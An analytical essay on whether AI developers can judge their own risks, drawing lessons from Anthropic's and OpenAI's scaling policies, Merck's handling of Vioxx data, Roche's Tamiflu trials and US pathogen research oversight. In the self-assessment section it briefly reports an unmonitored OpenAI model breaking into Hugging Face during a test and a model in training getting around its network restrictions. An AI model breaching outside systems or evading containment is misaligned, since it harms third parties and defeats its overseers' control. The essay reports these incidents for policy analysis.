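Some companies' safety rules take competition into account. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, reports that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. As late as May 2025, Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

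Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. Firstpost reported that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its current policy, Anthropic says that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It admits that this had not yet happened.

Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a significant lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has the lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. A model is "highly capable" if it could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. The policy contains no firm promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind,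 although Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, Anthropic had activated part of the policy by November.

People disagree about how much changed in February. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version from inside Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise its policy, and had always warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. A critic replied in the comments that the move from an unconditional promise to a conditional one was still massive. The critic seems to be right, because a company has to abandon an unconditional promise in public, but can carry on under a conditional one after deciding that a competitor is close.

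OpenAI has had a similar clause since April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause at the time. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

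There is a good reason for such clauses, since holding back prevents little harm if a competitor will release an equally dangerous model anyway. But they can lead even a developer with no financial conflict to make a harmful release. Suppose the developer counts everyone's benefits and harms in full, and believes that staying at the front is worth 5 to the world because of the safety research it can do there. It refuses the earlier release, which would cost society 200, if it is the only company with such a model. If a competitor may release an equivalent model with the same results, the developer's own release adds an expected loss of only 200 times the chance that the competitor holds back. Once the developer is more than 97.5 per cent sure that the competitor will go ahead, that loss is less than 5, so it releases the model.

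If the competitor reasons in the same way, both companies release because each is confident that the other will, and society loses the full 200. Each could truthfully say that its own decision hardly increased the overall risk, so each would meet that condition of OpenAI's clause.

Much therefore depends on who judges what competitors are doing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgement. But it requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, to approve a risk report in which comparison with other developers plays a major role. In the policy's recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic goes further and says the best approach is probably for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

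### The case for letting developers judge

Developers know their models better than anyone else, including what went into the training, and they can run tests that an outsider might need months to set up. This makes their estimate of the risk more accurate but does not change how much risk they will accept. In the original example, a selfish developer that knew for certain the probability was 3 per cent would still release the model. An outsider who knew less might misjudge the risk and refuse a safe model. It therefore makes sense to let someone else decide using the developer's knowledge, much as the FDA uses evidence from sponsors.

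Developers' knowledge also has limits. In July 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what it could do. That may have been an honest mistake, but it was also the less expensive assumption, since the monitoring OpenAI has introduced adds about 20 per cent to its computing costs.

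Self-assessment is also faster than outside review. Suppose the delay from outside review would reduce each model's benefit by a tenth, or 10. Stopping one model like the one in the example prevents a loss of 200 to society, which equals the benefit lost by delaying 20 harmless models. Speed is a good argument for self-assessment if dangerous models are much rarer than one for every 20 harmless ones, and a weak argument if they are more common.

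Reputation and liability, by contrast, increase the developer's share of the harm. They would have to raise that share from 2 per cent to about 7 per cent to make the example release unprofitable, and to 20 per cent, the same as the developer's share of the benefit, to make the developer decide as society would in every case. Increases of this size are plausible for ordinary harms, such as a leak of customers' data, where the victims know whom to sue and a large company can pay.

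A developer is much less likely to bear the full cost of a catastrophe than of a smaller harm. A company worth 500 cannot lose more than 500, even if the disaster costs 10,000. If it would gain 20 by releasing a model, it would still do so at a 3 per cent risk of losing everything, because its expected loss is only 15. Open weights make the problem worse, because victims may never learn which model an attacker used.

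The best evidence for self-assessment is that developers sometimes hold back. OpenAI has delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. In August 2026 it paused part of its training for two weeks, after the Hugging Face break-in and the finding that an earlier model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's own framework had committed it to pausing at that level, and that it had never before paused development over safety. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that in September a model in training got around its network restrictions, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

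Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin's complaints with a list of costly choices, including delaying a model called Mythos. thezvi agrees that the choices were costly but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Anthropic later postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei called this a precaution and said that no incident had prompted it, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. The company's shares rose 8 per cent, so restraint may cost a developer less than the model assumes, although one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence.

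These cases show that developers sometimes hold back, but not that they do so as often as they should, because even a selfish developer will sometimes wait. Suppose a delay would forfeit a tenth of the benefit but let the developer reduce the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The developer would lose 2 in revenue and avoid 4 in expected harm, so it would wait. If the delay forfeited a quarter of the benefit, the developer would lose 5 to avoid 4, so it would release immediately. Waiting would still be better for society, which would lose 25 in benefit and avoid 200 in expected harm.

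A developer also bears an unusually large share of the harm from the kinds of danger in OpenAI's cases. When a company's own model breaks into another firm's computers, the blame clearly falls on that company, and customers will not want an agent that ignores its limits. A developer has less to fear if a stranger misuses a copy of its published weights. OpenAI could also sell the model after a delay, so waiting cost it only part of the revenue.

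Judging how well self-assessment works also requires knowing how many models developers released that a disinterested judge would have stopped. Public announcements of delays are not enough to work out that number, and developers hold most of the evidence needed.

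## Control of the evidence in the rofecoxib and oseltamivir cases

Evidentiary asymmetry occurs when the party with a stake in a decision holds evidence that others cannot see or check. It can mislead even a judge who has no conflict of interest. An FDA reviewer with nothing to gain from approving a drug may still approve a harmful one if the sponsor's file leaves out some of the deaths.

One form of control is *withholding*, in which a company finishes a study and keeps the results to itself. In *selective reporting*, it releases only the studies, outcomes or time periods that favour the product. A company can also run studies that are too small or too short to find a particular harm, or that exclude the patients most likely to suffer it. It may then have nothing to hide, because it doesn't itself know whether the product causes that harm.

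Selective reporting can mislead people even if every trial is honest. Suppose a company runs ten independent trials of a useless drug, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly showing that the drug works. The chance that all ten show nothing is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so the chance of at least one positive result is about 40 per cent. If one trial is positive and the company publishes only that one, doctors see a well-run study in favour of the drug and don't know about the other nine. If a regulator asks for two positive trials, as the FDA did for decades, the chance that the company can supply them is about 9 per cent, compared with 0.25 per cent if it had run only two trials. A reader therefore needs to know how many trials there were, as well as how good the published ones are.

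A company can also select which results to report from a single trial. *Reporting bias in medical research* gives the example of celecoxib, an arthritis drug. A journal article reported that patients who took it had fewer stomach ulcers after six months than patients on other painkillers. The investigators already had the results for the full 12 months, which showed no advantage, but did not mention them.

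A small study can miss an increase in a harm that is already common. If eight in every 1,000 older patients have a heart attack each year, a six-week trial with 1,000 patients in each group should have about one heart attack in the placebo group. If the drug doubles the risk, there should be about two in the drug group. Nobody could tell that difference from chance, but a drug with this effect would cause thousands of heart attacks if millions of people took it for years.

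### Heart attacks in the VIGOR trial

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was an arthritis painkiller meant to cause fewer stomach ulcers and less stomach bleeding than older drugs of its kind, such as naproxen and ibuprofen. The FDA approved it in May 1999 after a six-month priority review. Sandra Kweder, an official in the agency's Office of New Drugs, later testified that the application covered about 5,000 patients on the drug and showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes.

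An FDA reviewer had nevertheless noted a theoretical concern that the drug might promote blood clots, and wrote that a larger database was needed to settle the question. Senator John Breaux read this out at a hearing in November 2004, published as the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), and asked how the agency could approve the drug with that question unsettled. Kweder replied that such doubts are common when a drug goes on sale, and that the agency knew more trials were under way. None of those trials focused mainly on heart attacks.

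The largest trial, VIGOR, compared rates of serious stomach problems in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis who took either rofecoxib or naproxen. Patients on rofecoxib took 50 milligrams a day, twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use. There was no placebo group, because people in constant pain would not have stayed in the trial without a painkiller. The investigators also excluded anyone taking low-dose aspirin to protect the heart, since aspirin itself causes stomach bleeding. Both choices were reasonable in a study of the stomach, but they made the results on heart attacks hard to interpret.

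Merck learned the preliminary results of the rofecoxib trial in March 2000. Rofecoxib was easier on the stomach, but the patients taking it had several times as many heart attacks. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the trial that November. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), written by the journal's editors, reported that the manuscript had left out three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group. The editors recalculated the results with and without these three.

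| Patients | Heart attacks on rofecoxib | Heart attacks on naproxen | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, as submitted | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39–17.37) |
| All, with the three added | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68–20.13) |
| Not in need of aspirin, as submitted | 9 | 4 | 2.25 (0.63–10.02) |
| Not in need of aspirin, with the three added | 12 | 4 | 3.00 (0.91–12.78) |

Omitting three heart attacks hardly changed the overall result, which was alarming either way. The omission mattered more for patients whose heart history did not call for aspirin. The article concluded that the difference in heart attacks was confined to people who should have been on aspirin, which would have reassured doctors about everyone else. All three omitted heart attacks occurred in patients outside that group, and Curfman and colleagues called the conclusion misleading.

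The editors had first seen the extra heart attacks in 2001, in data the FDA had made public, but assumed that they had happened too late to be included in the article. A memo obtained by subpoena in a lawsuit against Merck then showed that at least two of the article's authors had known about them by July 2000, more than four months before publication. The editors also found that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before its first submission.

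Merck replied, according to the Canadian journal CMAJ, that the three heart attacks happened after a cut-off date fixed in advance and so did not belong in the main analysis. A fixed date is good practice because it stops investigators from choosing whichever date gives the best result. But the cut-off for heart attacks came about a month before the one for stomach problems, so the trial counted the drug's benefit for longer than its main harm. CMAJ also quoted James Wright, a critic of the drug who had been an expert witness for five law firms, as saying that the journal that published the trial should have acted in 2001. That seems fair, since its editors could have published the corrected figures four years earlier without any memo.

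### The naproxen explanation

Patients in VIGOR had more heart attacks on rofecoxib than on naproxen. Either rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, and without a placebo group the trial could not show which. Merck favoured the second explanation, and its chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, gave the Senate Finance Committee three reasons. Earlier trials had found no difference between rofecoxib and placebo, two trials in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems had also found none, and laboratory work showed that naproxen, taken twice a day, makes blood less likely to clot, much as aspirin does.

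The explanation was possible, but only if naproxen protected the heart remarkably well. If rofecoxib had no effect, the 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib against 4 on naproxen would mean that naproxen had prevented 80 per cent of heart attacks. Even at the bottom of the confidence interval, a relative risk of 1.68, naproxen would have had to prevent about 40 per cent. Pooled observational studies later gave a figure of about 14 per cent. By the end of 2000, the randomised trials of rofecoxib combined had 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, which gives a relative risk of 2.30 (1.22 to 4.33). The estimate differed little whether the comparison was naproxen, another painkiller or a placebo.

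Merck gave doctors a more reassuring account. In 2001 it claimed a "favorable cardiovascular safety profile" for the drug in the headline of a press release. The FDA objected in a warning letter that Merck's promotional campaign played down potentially serious findings. Gilmartin told the senators that the headline reflected the trials against placebo and other painkillers, and that the FDA had closed the matter without requiring Merck to correct the release. Merck spent $160 million advertising Vioxx directly to consumers, according to the committee's chairman, and sold $2.5 billion worth of the drug in 2003.

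### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

Merck was also testing whether rofecoxib could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. One trial, protocol 078, enrolled 1,457 people with mild memory problems, and another, protocol 091, enrolled 692 who probably or possibly had the disease. Both had placebo groups, so researchers could separate the effects of rofecoxib from those of naproxen. The drug did not help in either trial. In protocol 078, patients taking it were more likely to be diagnosed with Alzheimer's than those on placebo.

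*Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) compares the death figures in Merck's internal analysis, its submission to the FDA, and its journal articles. The documents came out in litigation. Kronmal had been a paid expert for patients suing Merck, which is a reason to treat the interpretation with some care, although the counts come from Merck's files.

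| Deaths among patients | Rofecoxib | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Merck's internal analysis, April 2001: protocol 091 | 13 of 346 | 3 of 346 |
| Merck's internal analysis, April 2001: protocol 078 | 21 of 723 | 9 of 732 |
| Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001: protocol 091 | 14 of 346 | 8 of 346 |
| Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001: protocol 078 | 15 of 721 | 9 of 729 |

The internal analysis used the *intention-to-treat* method, which counts every patient's outcomes in the group they were assigned to, even if they stop taking the drug. Patients on rofecoxib died at about three times the rate of those on placebo, with a confidence interval from 1.55 to 5.77. In the report to the FDA, the figure for the same trials was about 1.7 times, because Merck had counted deaths differently. For protocol 091, Merck included deaths in the three months after the trial ended, which added five on placebo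 and one on rofecoxib. For protocol 078, it apparently left out patients who died more than two weeks after stopping treatment, which removed six deaths on rofecoxib and none on placebo.

Counting only patients who are still taking a drug is a legitimate method, and can be the better one if the harm ends when treatment does. But it can miss harm if the damage lasts, or if the drug makes people ill enough to stop taking it before they die. Psaty and Kronmal think investigators should always report the intention-to-treat result as well. The safety analysis plan for these trials had specified an intention-to-treat analysis, and Merck had the result three months before it wrote to the FDA.

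The FDA noticed the deaths anyway. In December 2001 it asked Merck whether the trial's safety monitoring board and ethics committees knew about them and had considered whether protocol 078 should continue. Merck answered that the differences were small and "most consistent with chance fluctuations". It had not told the ethics committees, and the trial had no safety monitoring board. The trial continued for roughly two more years, during which 20 patients on rofecoxib and 12 on placebo died. Merck gave the FDA the intention-to-treat figures in 2003.

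Merck cited the two trials as evidence that rofecoxib did not harm the heart. Its journal articles on them, published in 2004 and 2005, gave counts of deaths but no statistical tests, and described the drug as well tolerated. Kronmal analyzed the complete data and found 57 deaths on rofecoxib, 21 of them from heart disease, and 29 on placebo, 6 of them from heart disease.

American Medical News (2008) reported that Merck called the accusations "false, misleading or lack context" and maintained that it had provided complete mortality data. The company replied similarly to separate accusations that it had hired ghostwriters for articles and then put the names of prestigious academics on them. Whether Merck concealed the deaths depends on what counts as disclosure. The FDA received death counts in 2001 and noticed an excess, but it did not get the analysis that showed the excess most clearly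 until two years later.

### What the FDA could do with what it knew

The FDA knew more about VIGOR than doctors did. Merck sent the agency the findings in June 2000 and, according to CMAJ's timeline, reported the three extra heart attacks to it on 2 August, over three months before the *New England Journal* article appeared without them. In February 2001 the FDA posted a review that gave the full count of 20 heart attacks. Doctors could have looked it up, but few of the many who read the journal also read FDA reviews.

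The warning took another 14 months to reach the label. The FDA could not dictate a label's contents, so it spent over a year negotiating with Merck, according to the Pink Sheet's *FDA Authority To Require Rx Label Changes Would Be "Helpful," Kweder Says*. Congress gave the agency the power to order safety changes in 2007. The label they agreed on in April 2002 described the heart attacks in VIGOR and advised against long-term use of the 50-milligram dose, but it also included reassuring heart data from an Alzheimer's trial. David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, complained that the new information was not in the "Warnings" section. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham (2004) told the senators that the change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose, and that the agency should have banned that dose.

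Merck's own trial, APPROVe, settled the matter. It tested whether rofecoxib could prevent colon polyps in 2,586 patients, who took either 25 milligrams a day or a placebo for up to three years. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that 46 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, strokes and similar events, compared with 26 on placebo. *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* gives the relative risk as 1.92. An outside safety board, which could see the data while Merck could not, called the company on 23 September 2004. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide a week later.

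Merck's best defence is its conduct that week and its decision to run the trial at all. Gilmartin said the company had arranged with the FDA to track heart problems in three placebo-controlled trials with about 24,000 patients, and had withdrawn Vioxx although it thought it could have kept selling the drug with a stronger label. APPROVe also shows what an independent board can do. Protocol 078 made the same kind of comparison at the same daily dose, and Psaty and Kronmal think such a board would have stopped it early.

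The number of people rofecoxib harmed is still disputed. A widely quoted estimate is that it caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The calculation starts from the 106.7 million prescriptions that American pharmacies filled, 17.6 per cent of them for the high dose. It assumes that the standard dose doubled the risk of a heart attack, as in APPROVe, and that the high dose raised it fivefold, as in VIGOR. But among patients of Kaiser Permanente, a health plan in California, the standard dose raised the risk by about 23 per cent and the high dose tripled it, compared with people who had stopped taking such painkillers. With those figures, and if prescriptions for both doses lasted equally long, the same calculation gives roughly 30,000 to 50,000 cases.

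Even the Kaiser figures are uncertain, because the high-dose result depended on ten patients with heart disease and the standard-dose result was compatible with no effect. Kweder pointed out that in that study the standard dose looked about as risky as the usual doses of naproxen and diclofenac, another painkiller. If patients would otherwise have taken one of those, Vioxx added even less harm. All these estimates are still compatible with a very large number of heart attacks. Krumholz, who had taken part in the litigation, wrote in 2007 that nearly 30,000 people had brought claims against Merck. The company denied liability, and agreed that year to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the claims without admitting fault.

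### The unpublished trials of oseltamivir

Oseltamivir, which the Swiss company Roche sells as Tamiflu, treats influenza. Governments bought it in huge quantities from about 2005 because they feared a pandemic. Britain alone spent about £424 million on its stockpile. Governments mainly wanted the drug to prevent pneumonia and keep people out of hospital, since shortening flu by a day would hardly justify storing millions of doses.

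The evidence for those benefits came largely from a 2003 analysis that pooled ten trials and found that the drug reduced both hospital admissions and chest complications needing antibiotics by more than half. Roche had sponsored all ten trials, and *Reporting bias in medical research* notes that only two had appeared in journals. Anyone who wanted to check the other eight had to ask Roche. The FDA, which had seen the company's files, had approved the drug for treating symptoms, but the label stated that nobody had shown it to prevent complications. Health agencies that recommended the drug for that purpose were relying on weaker evidence than the FDA required.

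The Cochrane Collaboration, a network of researchers who review medical evidence, had at first repeated the favourable conclusion. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that the conclusion depended on trials the reviewers had never seen. They asked Roche for the data, and the company offered access under a confidentiality agreement, which they refused to sign. Roche then sent them extracts. The reviewers wanted the complete *clinical study reports*, which companies write for regulators. These reports can run to thousands of pages and contain the trial's original plan, its later amendments and details of individual patients who suffered harm. A journal article condenses all this into about ten pages. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, supplied parts of the reports in 2011, and Roche released the full set in 2013.

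Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, used study reports and regulators' comments instead of journal articles. They analysed 20 trials of oseltamivir with 9,623 participants. In adults the drug shortened symptoms by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It did not significantly reduce hospital admissions. Fewer patients on the drug reported pneumonia, but the trials had mostly not confirmed the diagnosis. The drug caused nausea in about one extra patient in 28 and vomiting in about one extra patient in 22. When healthy people took it as a precaution, it reduced their chance of flu with symptoms.

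Roche rejected the review's conclusions and criticised its methods. It argued that regulators around the world had seen its full data and approved the drug, and that public health agencies had good reasons for recommending it. The point about regulators is true but does not answer the main complaint. Regulators had approved the drug for a modest purpose, while the governments that stockpiled it expected more. Those governments' advisers could not check whether the trials supported that expectation.

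A more substantial objection is that the Cochrane figure includes the many patients who seem to have flu but are infected with something else, against which oseltamivir does nothing, and this makes the average effect smaller. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* describes a later re-analysis, which Roche funded through an unrestricted grant, that looked separately at patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza. In this group, symptoms ended about a day sooner with oseltamivir than with placebo, and 0.6 per cent of patients on the drug went into hospital, against 1.7 per cent on placebo. Patients without confirmed influenza got no benefit. The results for confirmed infections are a better measure of what the drug does to the virus, but the Cochrane figure is more useful to a doctor who must prescribe before the test comes back.

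The evidence that the drug reduced hospital admissions was weaker. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, published in 2023, also covered only confirmed infections and used Roche's study reports, which the *British Medical Journal* had put online. It pooled 15 trials with 6,295 patients and found no significant reduction in admissions. The relative risk was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.47 to 1.27), so the drug may halve admissions or have no effect on them. So few flu patients go into hospital that even 15 trials could not settle the question. After nearly two decades of stockpiling, the main reason for buying the drug remained unproven, and none of the trials had tested it in the kind of pandemic that governments feared.

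### Registers and reporting rules

An independent agency with the power to reject both drugs had approved them, but the sponsors still decided which trials to run, what to measure, which patients to include and what to send to the journals. The FDA's independence protected its own decisions to some extent, since it saw the extra heart attacks with Vioxx before doctors did and never accepted that Tamiflu prevented complications. But the doctors who prescribed Vioxx and the governments that bought Tamiflu depended on a published record that the sponsors had shaped. Even the FDA had to rely on Merck's method of counting deaths until it got the rest of the data.

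The main remedies make it harder to hide a trial. Registration requires investigators to list a trial and its intended outcomes publicly, so that others can notice if the results never appear or the outcomes change. Congress provided for a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 1997. *Transparency in ovarian cancer clinical trial results* reports that leading journals began in 2005 to refuse to publish trials that had not been registered in advance, and that a 2007 US law required results to be reported whether or not a journal had published them.

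According to *Clinical trial registration and reporting*, a trial covered by the present law must register within 21 days of enrolling its first participant and report its results within 12 months of the last data collection for the main outcome. The results must include all serious adverse events and deaths from any cause. If this rule had applied to protocol 091, Merck would have had to post the deaths by about autumn 2001, more than two years before its article appeared. The rule would have helped less with protocol 078, because the 12 months start only when a trial has finished collecting data. During a long trial, patients still depend on a monitoring board to notice deaths.

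The law also leaves large gaps. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* reports that the register held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, but that the reporting duty did not cover most of them. The duty exempts observational studies and phase 1 trials, the small first tests of a drug in people. For covered trials, Nicholas DeVito and colleagues at Oxford found in 2020 that sponsors had reported on time for about 41 per cent of those then due, and had reported at all for 64 per cent. *FDAAA legislation is working* gives a lower figure for an older sample, with results online for 73 of 243 trials, but the law did not cover all of those.

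*Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* explains that a 2016 rule allows the FDA to fine sponsors that fail to report trial results on time. The agency did not send its first formal notice of noncompliance until 2021. Sponsors that expect no penalty can treat the deadline as optional, and those with the most disappointing results have the most reason to do so. Missing results from a third of all trials would matter much less if those trials were a random sample.

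The EMA went further than the American rules by releasing the study reports themselves. It began providing them on request in 2010, and in 2016 it began publishing the reports behind new approvals without waiting for requests, with some redactions. It suspended most of this in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed in 2023. This remedy relies less on the sponsor's cooperation, because the agency already has the documents. But it covers only trials that a company submits to the agency, and few people have time to read thousands of pages; the Cochrane review took a determined team more than four years.

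### Counterparts for AI models

Trial registration has no real counterpart in AI. A developer does not have to announce which dangerous abilities it will test for, how, or what result would stop a release. It could test in ten ways whether a model can help with a biological weapon, and publish only the three tests in which the model did badly. Outsiders would have the same problem as doctors who see one trial out of ten. They would also find it hard to recognise a test too weak to find the danger, for example because the testers gave the model little time or poor instructions.

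The reporting of trial results has a partial counterpart in AI. Many developers publish a report with each major model, and a California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The developer still chooses the tests and writes the summary. AI has no equivalent of the American rule that a trial report must include every death, partly because there is no agreed list of results that every AI safety report should contain. No public body routinely publishes developers' full test records the way the EMA publishes study reports, and outside evaluators see what the developer agrees to show them.

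When a developer publishes a model's weights, a competent outside laboratory can download the model and rerun a safety test within days, whereas repeating the VIGOR trial would take thousands of patients and several years. The laboratory can also retrain the model to see what a hostile user could make it do. This makes it harder for the developer to hide a dangerous ability for long. But these checks happen only after publication, when the developer can no longer recall the model, whereas Merck could still withdraw Vioxx after releasing it.

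## Separating reviewers from funders in pathogen research

A federal agency that reviews a risky virus experiment has often asked for research of that kind and will count the results among its own achievements. This gives the agency an institutional conflict of interest. The FDA does not have this conflict when it reviews a new drug, because it did not ask the company to invent the drug.

### How a funder comes to judge its own programme

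*High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) handles pathogen research. An HHS agency, such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH), announces funding and invites proposals. Expert reviewers assess each proposal's scientific merit and note any hazards. If they recommend a proposal, NIH staff go through a checklist of safety issues, such as whether it involves a *select agent*, a pathogen or toxin on a federal list of the most dangerous. By then the agency has chosen the topic and its reviewers have recommended the project, so refusing it means giving up work the agency wanted.

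The conflict is stronger when the agency does the research itself. The FDA has its own laboratories, and its own managers approve the pathogen experiments in them, an arrangement few people would accept from a drug company. FDA officials told GAO that these managers weigh the risks against the work's potential benefit to the agency's mission, and that the agency had not turned down any pathogen project because of its risks. This doesn't prove that the managers were careless. The FDA's safety committees send proposals back until the researcher has dealt with their concerns, and the agency said it had funded none of the most worrying kinds of research.

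There are good reasons to involve the funder. Its staff know the science, they can change an experiment before it starts, and they can stop paying if the researcher breaks the conditions. Some funders are also strict. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the HHS agency that pays for vaccines and treatments against public health threats, refuses any proposal that its reviewers think involves gain-of-function research. ASPR probably loses little by this, since it wants products on their way to FDA approval. NIH would lose more from the same rule because it also funds basic research.

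Two studies published in 2012 show why it is hard to weigh the benefits of pathogen research against its risks. Researchers altered the H5N1 bird flu virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble ours. Supporters think this was valuable because it identified mutations that could let the virus spread among people. Critics reply that nobody knows whether those mutations will arise in nature, and that the work did not lead directly to any approved vaccine or drug.

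GAO interviewed eight experts about research of this kind. Seven said it had advanced knowledge of pathogens, although one of them called the advances incremental. They split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. Seven agreed it could be dangerous, but none of the literature GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely come from it. One expert thought it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt". If informed people disagree this much, a decision about such research depends heavily on who makes it.

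### Four projects under the 2017 framework

In late 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. In 2017 HHS adopted a framework for reviewing proposals that involve *enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. These are pathogens that could already spread widely and kill many people before someone made them more transmissible or more harmful.

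The process depended on a referral from the funder. A committee at NIH's infectious disease institute decided which of the proposals the institute was considering needed review by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH. Researchers whose proposals were referred could go through that review, change or remove the risky part, or submit a new proposal. An HHS panel assessed the risks, benefits and safety plans of the projects that reached it, and advised on whether to fund them. The panel was separate from the institute that wanted the research, but it was part of the department that would fund it.

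NIH had referred four projects by July 2025. Researchers changed or removed parts of three to make them acceptable for funding, and HHS did not fund the fourth. For two of the four, the panel recommended changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, but found no feasible, safer way to answer the same scientific question.

No project went through unchanged, so the panel was not a rubber stamp. It is harder to tell whether four was the right number of projects to review. NIH told GAO that it supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents covered by separate rules on *dual-use* research, meaning research that someone could misuse to cause serious harm. That figure does not show that NIH failed to refer projects, because work on a dangerous germ usually doesn't make it more dangerous. Some researchers may also have dropped risky experiments to avoid the review,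 so the framework may have prevented more than its four cases suggest. To find out whether NIH should have referred more projects, someone independent would have had to examine the proposals it did not refer.

### What GAO could and could not see

In 2023, GAO recommended that HHS standardise the framework's terms so that agencies would identify risky proposals consistently. It also recommended telling the public more about who carried out the reviews and how they applied the criteria. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and it had acted on neither recommendation by December 2025.

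The 2026 GAO report found that HHS agencies' procedures for assessing risk were consistent with federal biosafety guidance. GAO reviewed the procedures but did not reassess whether each project should have gone ahead. GAO also found that the agencies kept important results from the public. In December 2024 they sent the White House a report on the risks they had found in dual-use projects and the measures taken to address them, but did not publish that information.

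FDA officials said that no rule required them to publish it. Officials at ASPR and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were more willing, and suggested publishing how many projects they had reviewed and how many they had refused because of risk. GAO recommended that HHS regularly publish the outcomes of its reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk and the number of higher-risk projects it supported. HHS again neither agreed nor disagreed, but promised more openness once a new federal policy was in place.

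Totals of approvals and refusals would help outsiders judge a reviewer, but they would not be enough. An agency that refuses nothing may be receiving only safe proposals, or it may be approving dangerous ones. To tell the difference, an outsider needs at least a summary of the reasons for each decision, and some of those reasons may be too sensitive to publish.

### The wider review of 2024

In May 2024, the White House issued rules that required special review for more pathogen experiments, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have covered. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the change was prompted by the pandemic and by concerns about American-funded work in Wuhan, where researchers had altered bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19.

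Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised federal oversight, gave the rules an A minus, as Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times*. He thought they were much clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed by how little detail the public would get.

The 2024 policy changed which experiments needed review more than who decided. The departments that funded the riskiest work would still have reviewed it, and the funding agency would still have chosen whether to pay for it. In May 2025, before the policy had much chance to work, President Trump ordered a replacement. NIH suspended its funding for dangerous gain-of-function research the next month.

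### A proposal's path under the July 2026 policy

The replacement, the US Government policy of 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for *dangerous gain-of-function research*. An experiment falls under the ban if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, and it must also be capable of seriously harming society. The outcomes are:

- making an agent more harmful;
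- weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
- making it resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct agent.

Research counts as *potential* dangerous gain-of-function research only if relevant experts consider the likelihood of such an outcome more than trivial.

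Suppose a virologist wants to give one bat virus the surface protein of another, to learn which cells the protein can enter. The experiment might create a virus that infects people, though that isn't her aim. Before applying for a grant, she must state in writing whether her project meets either definition. An official at her university must certify, under penalty of law, that the application is truthful.

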